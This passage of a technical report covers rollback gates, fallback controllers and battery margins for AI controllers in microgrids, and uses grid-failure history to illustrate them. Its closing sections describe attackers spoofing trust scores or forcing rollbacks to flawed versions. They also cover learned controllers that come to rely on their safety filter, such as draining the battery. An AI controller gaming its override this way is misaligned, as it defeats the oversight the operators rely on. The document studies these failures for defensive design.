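That is 6.7% of its capacity. The battery must therefore be at 26.7% or more when the fault begins, or its charge will fall below the 20% floor before the generator takes over. If it starts at 26.7%, the gate reacts at 24.2% and the generator takes over at exactly 20%. The floor is realistic, since *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Local Interpretability for Transparent Microgrid Resilience Energy Management* (2025) keeps its simulated battery between 20% and 90% charge for safety and longevity.

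The minimum depends on the equipment and on what the operators can do:

| Situation | Energy used | Minimum charge when the fault begins |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 66.7 kWh | 26.7% |
| The battery has aged to 0.75 MWh | 66.7 kWh | 28.9% |
| The generator needs a second five-minute start | 108.3 kWh | 30.8% |
| The rollback also disconnects 0.3 MW of load | 41.7 kWh | 24.2% |
| The gate had limited battery power to 0.1 MW | 13.3 kWh | 21.3% |

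The trust score's threshold changes the minimum as well. The next table takes the earlier figures for the cumulative-sum test, for a shift of one standard deviation in the score, and adds the charge that each delay requires:

| Alarm limit h | False rollbacks a year | Average minutes to detect | Minimum charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,569 | 8.4 | 31.2% |
| 5 | 565 | 10.4 | 32.8% |
| 6 | 206 | 12.4 | 34.5% |
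| 11.3 | 1 | 23 | 43.3% |

Designers therefore have to choose the threshold, the detection delay and the physical margin together. If a team tuned the gate for one false rollback a year and left the battery margin at 26.7%, the gate would act too late on small faults. The table is also optimistic because it uses average delays, and many faults take longer to detect.

Holding 43% in reserve wastes much of the battery. The system can hold less in reserve, but will burn more diesel, if it starts the generator whenever the charge falls below the minimum and lets the AI controller continue. With the generator already running, the margin has to cover only the three minutes that detection takes, or 2.5 percentage points.

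The backup controller needs spare power as well as stored energy. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda et al., 2026) tests this kind of override on simulated pendulums and drones. The backup controller pushes harder as the pendulum tilts further, until the motor reaches its maximum. The override acts 1.9 degrees before that point, so the backup still has its full range of response. If the microgrid's battery is already discharging at its 0.5 MW limit when the load rises, no backup controller can draw more power from it.

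The battery margin also does not account for what happens once the generator is running. *Adaptive Reliability Reserves for Residential Battery Fleets* (2026) compares fixed reserves of 10% to 50% with reserves that vary with the risk of an outage, and notes that reliability depends on both the reserve and the demand that follows. A full 26.7% margin helps little if the evening load exceeds what the generator can supply.

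### The order of fallback

Engineers can rank the replacements and have the system use the first that qualifies. A sensible order for the microgrid is the previous model version, then a conventional controller, then holding the last setpoint, and finally a controlled shutdown.

Rolling back to the previous model version preserves most of the AI's benefit, but it helps only if the fault is in the newer version. If the charge sensor sticks at 60%, the previous version receives the same wrong reading and will probably make the same mistake. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) gives the equivalent warning about safety filters that use the same corrupted camera feed as the planner they check.

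Grid studies usually fall back to a conventional controller. In *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026), software estimates how the AI controller's command would change the flow on each line, then simulates the effect on frequency. If a line would overload, or the frequency would fall to the level at which the grid starts cutting off customers, a standard feedback controller acts instead. The paper argues that the system would therefore perform no worse than the industry does today. That seems too strong, because the conventional controller has to start from whatever state the AI controller's earlier commands have left the grid in, such as with a nearly empty battery.

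Holding the last setpoint doesn't require a working controller, so it can cover a brief loss of measurements or software. But the last setpoint may be the faulty command, so the system should store the last one that passed every check. The hold also needs a time limit, because a battery at 30% charge discharging at 0.3 MW reaches its minimum charge in 20 minutes.

Shutdown comes last here because it leaves people without power. The system can reduce the impact by disconnecting non-essential loads first. If the battery is at 21% and the generator is off, the system should go straight to this step, since nothing higher on the list can work in the time left.

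Other systems need a different order of fallbacks. The robots in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) try braking first, because the design assumes that engineers have verified braking from every state in which the robot may operate. If braking fails, they reverse to an earlier position, plan again, and finally request a human operator. The paper recommends that developers report how often a robot uses each step, because a robot that stays safe only by repeatedly stopping is not very useful.

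Improving the fallback may help more than improving the detector. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) analyzed failures in driving simulations and found 30 cases in which the fallback was active but not capable enough, and 9 in which detection was late or missing.

### Shutting down a reactor and disconnecting from a grid

Shutdown is usually the safe state for a reactor. Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, which is why NAMAC's discrepancy checker responds to a large mismatch with a shutdown signal. But radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat, at roughly 6% of full power just after shutdown, 1% an hour later and 0.5% after a day. In a reactor that produces 3,000 MW of heat, 1% is 30 MW, enough to damage the fuel if cooling stops. A rollback that ends in shutdown must therefore keep the fuel reliably cooled. This matters for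 a system like NAMAC, which recommends pump speeds.

A power grid has no such resting state, because customers keep drawing power when a generator stops. Disconnecting equipment to protect it can make conditions worse for everything still connected. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, found that voltage rose fast and generators disconnected in a cascade during the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that the cascade lasted about 90 seconds and that the lost load was 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. Restoring power took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal. This evidence comes from conventional equipment, but an AI rollback could set off the same process. If one company's AI controlled 2,000 grid-connected batteries at 0.5 MW each, and a shared fault made them all disconnect, the grid would lose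 1,000 MW at once.

Grid-connected batteries should therefore normally stay connected after a rollback and follow a simple rule, with any reduction in output spread over time. Batteries and reactors also affect each other. Shutting down a large reactor protects it but may take 1,000 MW off the grid within seconds.

### Handing over without a jump

A replacement controller can disturb the plant merely by starting. Many conventional controllers compute their output as

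u = Kₚ × e + I

where e is the current error, Kₚ is a fixed gain and I is a total built up from past errors. Suppose the AI controller is discharging the battery at 0.3 MW, the frequency is 0.05 Hz too low, and Kₚ is 2 MW per Hz. A freshly started controller has I = 0, so its first command is 0.1 MW, and the battery's output drops by 0.2 MW just when the island needs more power. The remedy is to choose I so that the first command equals the present output:

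I = 0.3 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.2 MW

The controller then starts at 0.3 MW and moves to its own answer from there. Engineers call this bumpless transfer.

In another version, each controller computes only the change in output and adds it to a running total that all the controllers share. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) demonstrated this with two conventional controllers. The output stayed smooth when control switched between them, both in steady conditions and during a disturbance.

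Controllers with more internal memory, including some neural networks, need more preparation. *Data-driven stabilization of an oscillating flow with LTI controllers* (2024) used recent signals to set a new controller's internal state, so that its output would match the previous controller's. The microgrid could similarly run the last half hour of measurements through the restored model before giving it control.

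A smooth start prolongs the error when the present output is wrong. If the correct discharge is 0.1 MW and the fallback controller takes five minutes to ramp down steadily from 0.5 MW, the battery loses an extra 16.7 kWh, or 1.7 percentage points of charge. The designers have to include that loss in the margin, or accept a jump in output when the battery is close to its minimum charge.

### Rehearsing the fallback and sealing the stored versions

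A generator that started in five minutes when it was new may take eight on a cold morning, which would raise the minimum charge from 26.7% to 29.2%. Regularly rehearsing a real handover and timing it gives the designers an up-to-date start time. It also reveals missing files and expired passwords before a rollback is needed. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* goes further and bars an AI system from safety-relevant actions while anything prevents its rollback or shutdown. Under that rule, sending the microgrid's generator away for repair would suspend the AI controller's authority unless another fallback qualified.

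Stored versions also need protection against tampering and accidental changes. A digital signature is a code computed from a file's contents with a secret key. If the contents change, the code no longer matches and the loader can refuse the file. Signing the seven parts as one package also prevents a partial restoration. But a valid signature shows only that the package has not changed since engineers signed it. An attacker could provoke a rollback to an old version that has a valid signature and a known security flaw, so the loader also needs a list of withdrawn versions.

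The system must also confirm that every device has switched. In *State-Machine Governance of Adaptive Enforcement*, Agbedo and Qu (2026) tested this with ZTGuard, a research system that governs how AI recommendations change network-security settings. Each rollback has a named earlier state and a 60-second limit, and ZTGuard checks that all devices agree before it declares a change complete. They ran 36 scripted scenarios with simulated devices, once with ZTGuard and once with a script that imitated human operators.

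ZTGuard never left devices in conflicting states, while the script did so twice. In the four scenarios with a timed rollback, ZTGuard met the limit in three and the script in one. In the scenario where both missed it, a slow device connection delayed rollback to 121 seconds with ZTGuard and 144 with the script. Four simulated cases from another field are weak evidence, but a microgrid can clearly have a similar delay. An inverter that responds a minute late at full discharge uses another 0.8 percentage points of charge.

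### Testing a withdrawn version before reuse

Engineers should first check the log to see whether the withdrawn version was at fault. If the rollback was false, the version needs no repair, but its list of tested conditions must still match the plant. If the version was faulty, repairing it creates a new version that must be validated separately.

*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) sets out a sequence for introducing a new version. Software first checks that the version fits the existing interfaces and permissions, and that the system could still recover from a failure. The version then runs in isolation, and then in "shadow" mode, where it receives live inputs but controls nothing. It gains control only after these steps, under monitoring and sometimes with restrictions.

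In simulated robot tasks, versions installed without these steps succeeded 72.9% of the time, but by the sixth round of upgrades the unsafe activation rate had reached 60%. Versions installed with the steps succeeded 67.4% of the time and had no unsafe activations. Shadow running exposed the 40% of regressions that tests in isolation had missed. Rollback worked in 79.8% of cases where a version deteriorated after activation.

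For the microgrid, engineers would replay the incident that caused the withdrawal, but passing that test proves little because they designed the repair around it. Under Lonkar's rule, a version changed in response to test results needs fresh test cases. After those tests and a period of shadow running, the gate could allow 0.1 MW of battery power before restoring the full 0.5 MW. Of these steps, only the 0.1 MW stage tests the AI controller's own commands on the plant.

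All of this can fail if the test overrates updates. In a purely statistical simulation, Lonkar gave harmful updates a true effect of −0.10 and required an apparent gain of at least 0.05 for an update to pass. When the evaluator overrated updates by 0.25, the harmful ones appeared to gain 0.15, and at least one passed in 2,997 of 3,000 runs. Measuring the evaluator's bias on separate cases and correcting for it stopped every harmful update. But when those cases were unrepresentative and showed a bias of only 0.05, harmful updates passed in all 3,000 runs. Similarly, a microgrid simulator that still models a new 1 MWh battery would overrate a controller that drains the real, aged one too far.

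Lonkar also compares essential abilities with a fixed reference version, because small losses can add up unnoticed when each version is compared only with the one before it. If each update may perform 2% worse than the last, ten updates can reduce performance by about 18% without any of them failing a test.

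## What does a false rollback cost?

The threshold rule needs a value for C_false, the cost of a false rollback. This cost is usually small at a single site but can be very large when many controllers roll back at once. The best evidence for the large cost comes from ordinary grid equipment without AI.

### Costs at a single site

If the microgrid's gate rolls back needlessly and the fallback controller starts the diesel generator and runs it for half an hour at 0.3 MW, the generator produces 150 kWh. At the earlier rate of 526 false rollbacks a year, that adds up to 79 MWh. Much of this energy is not wasted, because the battery stores it for later. The loss is greatest when the stored diesel energy leaves the battery too full to take the next day's solar power.

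The engine also starts 526 extra times a year, and cold starts wear it more than steady running does. Each false rollback switches controllers twice, once to the fallback and once back. Without a matched handover, either switch can disturb the island's frequency.

On a large grid, a false rollback that cuts a plant's output also uses up reserve. Operators hold enough spare capacity to cover the largest single loss they plan for, so a needless disconnection leaves less for a necessary one until they rebuild the reserve. In North America that reserve is shrinking. The forced outage rate of conventional generators rose to 9.2% in 2025, compared with a usual 7% to 8%, according to the American Public Power Association's (2026) summary of the latest annual review by NERC, the continent's grid reliability regulator.

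Someone also has to find out whether each rollback was justified. Grid companies already do this for misoperations, the industry's term for protection equipment that acts needlessly, acts late or fails to act. Under the rule described in *Investigation of Misoperations on the North American BPS* (Sticht, 2021), the owner must identify the misoperation, notify any other owner involved within 120 days, and either plan a correction or formally explain why not. At one hour per case, 526 false rollbacks would take more than a quarter of one person's working year. ReliabilityFirst, which covers part of the eastern United States, warns in its *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) that companies in a hurry to restore power often skip a proper diagnosis before re-energising equipment, which can lead to the same misoperation again.

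The microgrid's operators would see more than 500 false rollbacks for every real one, and they could reasonably stop trusting the gate. They might then raise its threshold or switch it off. In the earlier example with a cost ratio of 1,000, switching it off would give up 950 units of prevented loss a year, so this could easily be the largest loss that false rollbacks cause. We can only guess how quickly operators would lose patience with an AI gate.

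A false rollback does almost no harm when the fallback would have done nearly the same thing as the controller, as on the festival evening described earlier, when the battery had plenty of charge. It does much more harm when the fallback interrupts operation, as when NAMAC's checker shuts down the reactor because of an unfamiliar but harmless state. If a 1,000 MW reactor needed a day to restart, one false shutdown would lose 24,000 MWh of generation, and the grid would have to replace 1,000 MW within seconds.

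### How often relays act needlessly

Protective relays have disconnected equipment automatically for decades, and their owners report the mistakes. These reports are the best available record of what needless automatic action does to a power system, although they are not evidence about AI.

NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) counts 1,085 misoperations against 19,370 protection operations in 2024, a rate of 5.6%. The count was the lowest in five years. Regional figures for 2025 are mixed. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026) reports that the Texas rate rose from 4.6% to 6.0%. WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) gives a rate of 4.3% for the western grid in the last quarter of 2025.

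Sticht found that a substantial majority of the misoperations in NERC's data are unnecessary trips. In the western figures, six of the 53 misoperations were slow trips or failures to trip during a fault, so at most 47 were unnecessary trips. WECC considers those six more serious because the fault stays on the system longer and more distant equipment has to clear it. That supports treating a miss as worse than a false alarm.

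Relay trips are justified far more often than the microgrid gate's rollbacks, because a short circuit usually pushes current far above normal, while a trust score can drop for many harmless reasons.

Needless trips also tend to happen when the grid is already under stress. Sticht found that about half occur during a fault on the system. Because a fault on a high-voltage line typically lasts less than a tenth of a second, those trips are concentrated in a minute fraction of the year. MRO, the reliability body for the north-central region, finds that unnecessary operations in some protection schemes can make an event much more severe. Of the 60 transmission events that NERC analysed for 2024, 34 involved a misoperation of some kind. The 1965 blackout, which cut off about 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada, began when a relay with a faulty setting tripped a single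 230 kV line.

Wrong settings remain a leading cause of misoperations. They accounted for 41% of western misoperations in 2024, and WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) lists 88 such cases, up from 55 the year before. It suggests that unfamiliar new digital relays and the loss of experienced staff may have contributed. Engineers can also get a trust gate's score weights, thresholds, margins or waiting times wrong. Regular review seems to help. In ReliabilityFirst's region, where engineers review misoperation reports every quarter, annual misoperations fell from 277 in 2016 to 133 in 2024.

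### The Blue Cut Fire

On 16 August 2016, a wildfire in southern California reached a corridor of high-voltage lines and caused 15 faults by the end of the day. The fault at 11:45 cleared normally in 42 milliseconds. No solar plant lost its connection to the grid, yet solar output dropped by 1,178 MW. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) traces the loss to the inverters, the devices that convert a solar panel's direct current into alternating current for the grid:

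| Approximate loss | Cause | What the inverters did |
|---|---|---|
| 700 MW | They calculated a frequency below 57 Hz | Tripped, then waited about five minutes |
| 450 MW | Voltage fell below 90% of normal | Paused, then returned over about two minutes |
| 100 MW | Excess direct current, for unknown reasons | Tripped |

The true frequency never went below 59.867 Hz. A fault distorts the voltage wave and can shift it suddenly, so an inverter that calculates frequency from a very short piece of the wave may get a value that is far off. These inverters tripped if the calculated frequency stayed below 57 Hz for just 10 milliseconds, less than one cycle of a 60 Hz wave. When manufacturers played recordings of the fault back into their inverters, one inverter model made this error.

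The threshold came from a misunderstanding of NERC's standard, which listed "instantaneous trip" for frequencies of 57 Hz and below. The standard allowed a generator to disconnect at those frequencies if it needed to protect itself, but many manufacturers thought disconnection was required. They built this reading into large numbers of inverters, so a measurement error that would have been trivial at one site removed 700 MW of generation.

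The manufacturer and the Californian grid operator agreed to delay low-frequency trips by five seconds and high-frequency trips by two. They also agreed to cut the wait before restarting from about five minutes to 150 seconds. The shorter wait matters for rollback because hysteresis lengthens the time before a controller is restored. A gate that requires six good readings at one-minute intervals would keep a whole fleet on its fallback for longer than most of these inverters stayed off.

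### Early disconnections in the Iberian blackout

The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal shows what can happen when one disconnection leads to another. That June, EPRI (2025), an electricity research institute, presented early data from the investigation indicating that southern Spain lost 2.2 GW of generation within 20 seconds. ENTSO-E's final report lists generator disconnections as one of many interacting causes, alongside oscillations and gaps in voltage control.

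The safety margin was 5 kV at most. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV in transient conditions, according to Power Magazine's account of the report, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some generators disconnected too early because their thresholds were below the required limit. Some also tripped with no time delay, when a short wait might have let a voltage spike pass. Enlit, another trade publication, adds that some plants measured voltage away from the point where they connect to the grid, so the threshold applied to a different voltage from the one in the rules. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) reports that rooftop solar units also disconnected, through their own inverter protection.

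Generators can help hold voltage down. When some disconnect, the lines also carry less power, which tends to raise their voltage further, and more generators reach their limits. Many of the later disconnections were probably correct for protecting the equipment, since excessive voltage can damage a plant that stays connected, but the grid still collapsed. Correct settings might not have prevented the collapse, because ENTSO-E found many other causes, though its recommendations include stricter adherence to protection settings, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026).

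### How a whole fleet can roll back at once

This mechanism needs only many devices that check the same kind of signal against similar limits, so it is not specific to solar panels or voltage. It has recently occurred on the demand side, in data centres. Texas RE recounts that about 1,500 MW of data-centre load dropped off the grid at once after a lightning arrestor failed on a 230 kV line in Virginia.

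AI controllers with trust scores would be prone to the same failure. Suppose the company in the earlier example gives all 2,000 of its 0.5 MW grid-connected batteries the same model and gate, and each gate gives a false alarm in 0.1% of minutes. On average, two batteries roll back each minute. If the alarms are independent, more than ten batteries roll back together in only about four minutes a year. If every gate instead responds to the same disturbance, all 2,000 roll back together 526 times a year.

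The log at any one site would look the same in both cases, with 526 false rollbacks a year, so no amount of testing on a single battery can show which kind of fleet it belongs to.

Rollbacks are unlikely to be independent, because copies of one model share the same gaps in their training data, and grid frequency is almost the same everywhere on a connected network. Training data also typically lack major grid faults, so during one, scores based on disagreement or unfamiliar inputs would tend to fall everywhere within moments. A fallback that keeps the batteries connected reduces the damage but does not eliminate it. If the AI controllers were each discharging at 0.4 MW and the fallback commands 0.1 MW, the grid still loses 600 MW.

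The rollbacks can then cause more rollbacks. In a simplified model, each one disturbs the grid enough to trigger r others on average, so an initial 20 grow to

20 / (1 − r)

The total is 40 if r is 0.5 and 200 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the process continues until the fleet runs out of batteries.

The right threshold for one battery depends on whether the others roll back at the same time. When a missed fault does 1,000 units of damage and a lone false rollback does 1, the threshold is about 0.1%. If a simultaneous rollback does 400,000 units of damage, each battery's share is 200, and the threshold rises to 200/1,200, or about 17%.

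### Remedies and what they cost

Waiting for one more reading before acting would prevent a rollback caused by a brief disturbance. For the microgrid's battery, a one-minute wait uses at most 0.8 percentage points of charge, which matters little unless the battery is near its minimum charge. Waiting would not prevent a rollback during a longer disturbance. After the Blue Cut fault, the frequency took about seven minutes to recover, so a gate that treats unusual frequency as a warning would still have raised the alarm a minute later.

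Random delays spread the change out. If each of the 2,000 batteries waits for a random time between zero and five minutes, the 1,000 MW of output falls by about 200 MW a minute, which gives other plants time to respond. Any battery whose score recovers in the meantime can cancel its rollback. The drawback is that a faulty controller may keep discharging for up to five extra minutes. To cover that, each site needs another 4.2 percentage points of charge, or 83 MWh across the fleet. A battery that fails a hard check, such as the one on its 20% floor, should roll back without delay.

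The company could also limit how many batteries roll back at once. With a limit of 100 every five minutes, the grid never loses more than 50 MW in one step. But if the fault is real and shared, such as a bad model update, the last group waits 95 minutes, and a full battery reaches its floor in 96. The limit also needs a coordinator and working communications, either of which could fail during the disturbance. Releasing updates to a few sites at a time makes a shared fault less likely, but it also delays urgent fixes.

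If sites use different thresholds, a moderate disturbance triggers rollbacks at only some of them, though a severe one can still cross every threshold. Sites with strict thresholds will have more false rollbacks, and sites with loose ones will miss more faults. The thresholds should differ only above a common minimum, because the Spanish generators had varied settings and some were too sensitive. Using several different models is probably more effective, since a single inverter model misread the frequency in the Blue Cut tests, but the company would have to validate and maintain each one.

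A ride-through requirement requires equipment to stay connected during disturbances of a stated size and length. For an AI fleet, the equivalent rule would forbid the gate from cutting a battery's output sharply during a short grid fault unless a hard check fails. The rule should clearly distinguish where a rollback is allowed from where it is required, given the trouble that "instantaneous trip" caused. Staying connected puts more stress on equipment, and older devices may be unable to comply. One manufacturer told NERC that 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement to keep supplying current at low voltage. For some other inverters, the manufacturer no longer existed.

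Progress has been slow even though the cause is known. NERC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018) covers a similar loss during another California fire in October 2017, and NERC's *2023 Southwest UT Disturbance Report* describes a widespread loss of solar power in Utah in April 2023. Texas RE still found wind and solar inverters failing to ride through low voltage in 2025, although the incidents were becoming fewer and smaller.

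## How can the mechanism fail when it is needed?

A rollback protects the plant only if the trust score falls when the AI controller goes wrong, the score falls early enough, and whatever takes over works. This section covers failures of each condition in that order, then the harder cases in which an attacker manipulates the score, the controller adapts to the score that gates it, or an operator has to take over.

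### Wrong and confident

Copies of a model can disagree about a change only if their predictions depend on it. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested this on a simulated robot that pushes a block across a surface. Three networks predicted the block's next position from camera images. Partway through a run, Khan and Šiljak changed the simulated world and compared the results with an identical run without the change:

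| Change | Error in the block's position | Disagreement | Gap between prediction and next observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | ×2.79 | ×0.77 | ×2.08 |
| Higher friction | ×1.45 | ×1.07 | ×1.30 |
| Sudden shove, in the same step | ×11.2 | ×1.00 | ×5.08 |

On the slippery floor, the error nearly tripled while disagreement fell by about a quarter. An alarm set to a 5% false-alarm rate went off in only 2% of these runs. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the block's motion, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

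The networks used the pusher's velocity but not the block's response to earlier pushes, which is what reveals a slippery floor. Khan and Šiljak therefore doubt that a more varied ensemble would help. Their networks were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the original model, but the fully trained original did not use the block's response either.

The microgrid's aged 0.75 MWh battery could cause the same failure. At 0.3 MW, it loses 0.67 percentage points of charge a minute instead of 0.5. If the AI controller's copies use the present charge and load but not the recent rate of change, their inputs all look ordinary and they agree. Comparing predictions with measurements, as in the table's last column, fixes this. The comparison should use the change in charge, which is already 33% off in the first minute, rather than the total charge, which made the same fault look small in the ζ example.

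A trust score can also fail because its error measure is uninformative. *MxGPS* (2026) compares networks that estimate voltages across a power grid. Three of them had an average error of about 2% of nominal voltage, which looks competitive, but they predicted nearly the same voltage everywhere. When the true voltage rose by one unit, their estimates rose by less than 0.1 units. A trust score based on average error would be high for these networks, so engineers should also test whether the estimates track changes in the true voltage.

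### One faulty sensor for both

Some faults mislead the AI controller and the gate together, as the stuck charge sensor did in an earlier example. Suppose the controller is faulty in 1% of hours and the gate misses 1% of faults. If these failures are independent, one hour in 10,000 has an undetected fault. If a tenth of the controller's faults come from a sensor that also causes the gate to miss them, about 11 hours in 10,000 do. Cutting the gate's miss rate for the other faults to 0.1% would only lower this to about 10.

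A shared model can cause the same problem as a shared sensor. *Trust-Calibrated Certified Repair for Physics-Constrained Decisions under Localized Model Misspecification* (2026) discusses software that adjusts proposed generator settings until they satisfy the grid's limits. The software checks the settings using a model of the grid, which may be accurate overall but wrong in places. For example, line properties drift with temperature, and records of which lines are connected lag behind the actual switching. The software can then report success even though the settings push the real grid past its limits.

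In the microgrid, the charge meter may contain such a model. Many meters count the energy that enters and leaves the battery and divide by its capacity. If the meter is still set to 1 MWh, the aged battery reaches its real 20% floor when the meter shows 40%, and is empty when the meter shows 25%, so the hard check on the 20% floor would never trigger. Comparing predicted with measured charge would not help either, because both would be calculated from the same wrong capacity.

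The defence is a measurement that does not depend on that assumption, such as battery voltage, which drops as the battery empties. Physical laws that tie measurements together also help. *Learning a Generalized Model for Substation Level Voltage Estimation in Distribution Networks* (2025) tested several methods by adding noise and bias to some of the measurements in simulated networks. Every method lost accuracy, but those with physics-based layers lost less because the layers helped reject inconsistent readings. The test assumed that the operator knew the network's layout exactly, so it did not cover outdated switching records.

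### Faults that outrun the score

In the shove experiment, the error rose elevenfold before disagreement changed, because the displaced block was not yet in the images that the networks used. Two steps later the images included the block, but disagreement was 26% below normal, so waiting for more readings would not have helped.

Even a good score arrives at least one reading late. The battery reserve calculated earlier can cover this delay, but only if the designers know how long it is. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) point out in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* that the software and processors used for neural networks are built for average speed, so individual answers can take much longer. A sensible rule is to treat a late score as a failed one.

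*Organising AI for safety* (Gazos, Kahn and colleagues, 2025), a study by sociologists and computer scientists of proposals for AI in microgrids, identifies a related conflict in fault detection. A more complex model can distinguish more kinds of fault but takes longer to respond, and a microgrid has little stored momentum to slow events down. The study recommends backing up a central AI detector with simple, faster local devices. This adds equipment and more ways for the parts to interact, but there seems to be no good alternative for fast faults.

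### A baseline that drifts with the plant

Slow faults are also hard to detect. Zhang lists degrading transformer insulation, corroding connectors and ageing cables as changes that are often indistinguishable from random noise. TRAP missed declines spread over minutes, and a gate with a moving reference can miss declines spread over months.

Suppose the microgrid's gate compares each day's trust score with the average of the previous 30 days and raises an alarm if the score is at least 0.10 lower. If the score falls by 0.002 a day, it is never more than 0.031 below that average. After 200 days, it has dropped from 0.75 to 0.35 without an alarm. A gate that compared the score with a fixed reference of 0.75 would raise an alarm on day 50.

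Scheduled recalibration can hide a decline in the same way if engineers use data recorded after the controller began to get worse. They should keep the original reference alongside the current one and explain any lasting difference before accepting a new baseline. A fixed reference will cause some false alarms when the seasons change, so comparing with the same month a year earlier is better once the data exist.

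Gazos and colleagues note that neural networks often do not detect when the plant has moved beyond what they can handle, so engineers cannot tell from the output alone when the controller needs retraining.

### The 2003 blackout and a backup that inherited the fault

Even a timely rollback fails if the fallback depends on the same faulty part. *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control* (2024) describes a home energy system in which a simple battery rule replaces the learned controller when the controller's commands are too far from feasible. The safety layer that corrects the learned controller also sets the car charger's maximum power for the fallback. This is reasonable because too much charging could trip the main breaker, but a wrong limit in that layer would affect both controllers.

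The best-documented case of such a failure in a grid control room did not involve AI. On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began in the Ohio network of the utility FirstEnergy, whose operators relied on software alarms to tell them when a line tripped or a limit was exceeded. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official investigation report, gives this sequence:

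| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalls |
| 14:41 | The main server fails, and its programs move to the backup server |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails |
| 15:05 | The first of three 345 kV lines trips |
| 15:08 | Technicians finish restarting the main server, but the alarms stay frozen |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | The second and third lines trip |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the technicians that the alarms are not working |

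Two processes had gained write access to the same data at the same time, according to the software supplier's account in The Register (2004). This corrupted the data, which sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The system transferred the program to the backup server as programmed, but the program was still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later.

The restart failed for a different reason. Diagnostics confirmed that every expected process was running, but the alarm process was producing nothing. The technicians did not ask the control room whether alarms had returned. FirstEnergy's system also had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system.

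The software fault was only one cause of the blackout. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) blames decisions by people and organisations, and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation. All three lines tripped because they touched overgrown trees, while carrying less than their emergency ratings. But because the alarms had frozen, the operators missed their chance to respond. The task force's modelling indicates that disconnecting some customers around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have prevented the later loss of another major line, Sammis–Star.

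A rollback could repeat the error if the restored controller takes over the failed one's memory. The smooth handover described earlier runs the last half hour of measurements through the restored model. If a faulty sensor produced those measurements, the restored model starts with the same mistake. When the cause of a rollback is unknown, starting from fresh, independently checked readings and accepting a jump in output is safer.

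Rehearsals should include faults too. FirstEnergy's backup server failed because it received the stalled program, so a rehearsal that switched off a healthy server would probably have missed the problem. For the microgrid, engineers should rehearse rollback with a frozen sensor, a stalled program and a backlog of unprocessed data. They can test the gate by regularly feeding a known bad score to a test copy and checking that it issues a handover command.

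Isolating the AI controller from its backup also helps, because a crash or intrusion on the AI side should then leave the backup working. Nesti and colleagues run the AI controller in one isolated section of a computer, and the monitor, backup controller, sensor inputs and actuator outputs in another. They tested this design on a pendulum and a small rover. Both sections are on the same chip, however, so a hardware or power failure could still stop both.

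The problem grows when several parts of a microgrid use AI. Gazos and colleagues warn that an AI energy manager may depend on an AI forecast and an AI fault detector, so one unreliable module can cause failures throughout the system. They suggest keeping a conventionally programmed controller ready to take over. To be independent of the AI modules, this backup would need its own forecast or a rule that works without one.

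### Deliberate interference

An attacker can use false data to keep the trust score high while the AI controller does harm, or to lower the score and force a return to an older version with known weaknesses. Zhang notes that false measurements can evade the conventional anomaly detection in grid control systems, but the attacks in Zhang's tests were not designed to keep the score normal.

Independent measurements make the first kind of attack harder, because the attacker has to falsify several readings consistently. They help most if they reach the gate by a separate route, so that access to one network is not enough. Signing versions and keeping a list of withdrawn ones, as described earlier, limits which versions a forced rollback can restore.

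The system should also limit repeated rollbacks. If two happen within an hour, for example, the microgrid could switch to its conventional controller until someone has investigated, rather than work back through older AI versions. But an attacker who can trigger rollbacks can then keep the AI controller out of service. Hysteresis already allows this to some extent, since a gate that requires six good readings in a row will never restore authority if every sixth reading is bad. Losing the AI controller for a day is acceptable if the fallback can run the plant for that long, so designers should size the fallback, including its fuel supply, for days of use.

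### Learning to rely on the fallback

An AI controller can adapt to its gate during operation only if it keeps learning. One with frozen weights may still have adapted during training if the gate was already in place.

Suppose the microgrid's battery is at its 20% floor. Whether the AI controller commands 0.3 MW or 0.5 MW, the gate blocks the command and the fallback disconnects some load. Both commands lead to the same result and earn the same reward, so the reward gives the controller no signal that either is dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing. If the reward counts diesel costs but not the fallback's interventions, the controller may learn to drain the battery and rely on the fallback.

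In experiments, controllers trained with overrides have come to depend on them. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained simulated robot teams with a filter that corrected unsafe moves. When the filter was removed, robots trained with a common learning method collided in 98% of episodes. The filter had hidden the consequences of unsafe moves and kept near-collisions out of the training data.

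One remedy is to have the robots learn only from the corrected moves, and to train them to copy the filter's outputs in artificial near-collision situations. After this training, robots that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes without a filter. Robots that observed the whole scene still collided in up to 8.3% of episodes in the most crowded scenes.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a milder effect in a two-player version of the game Snake, where a "shield" blocked risky moves. The table gives wins in 1,000 games:

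| Training | Playing without the shield | Playing with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
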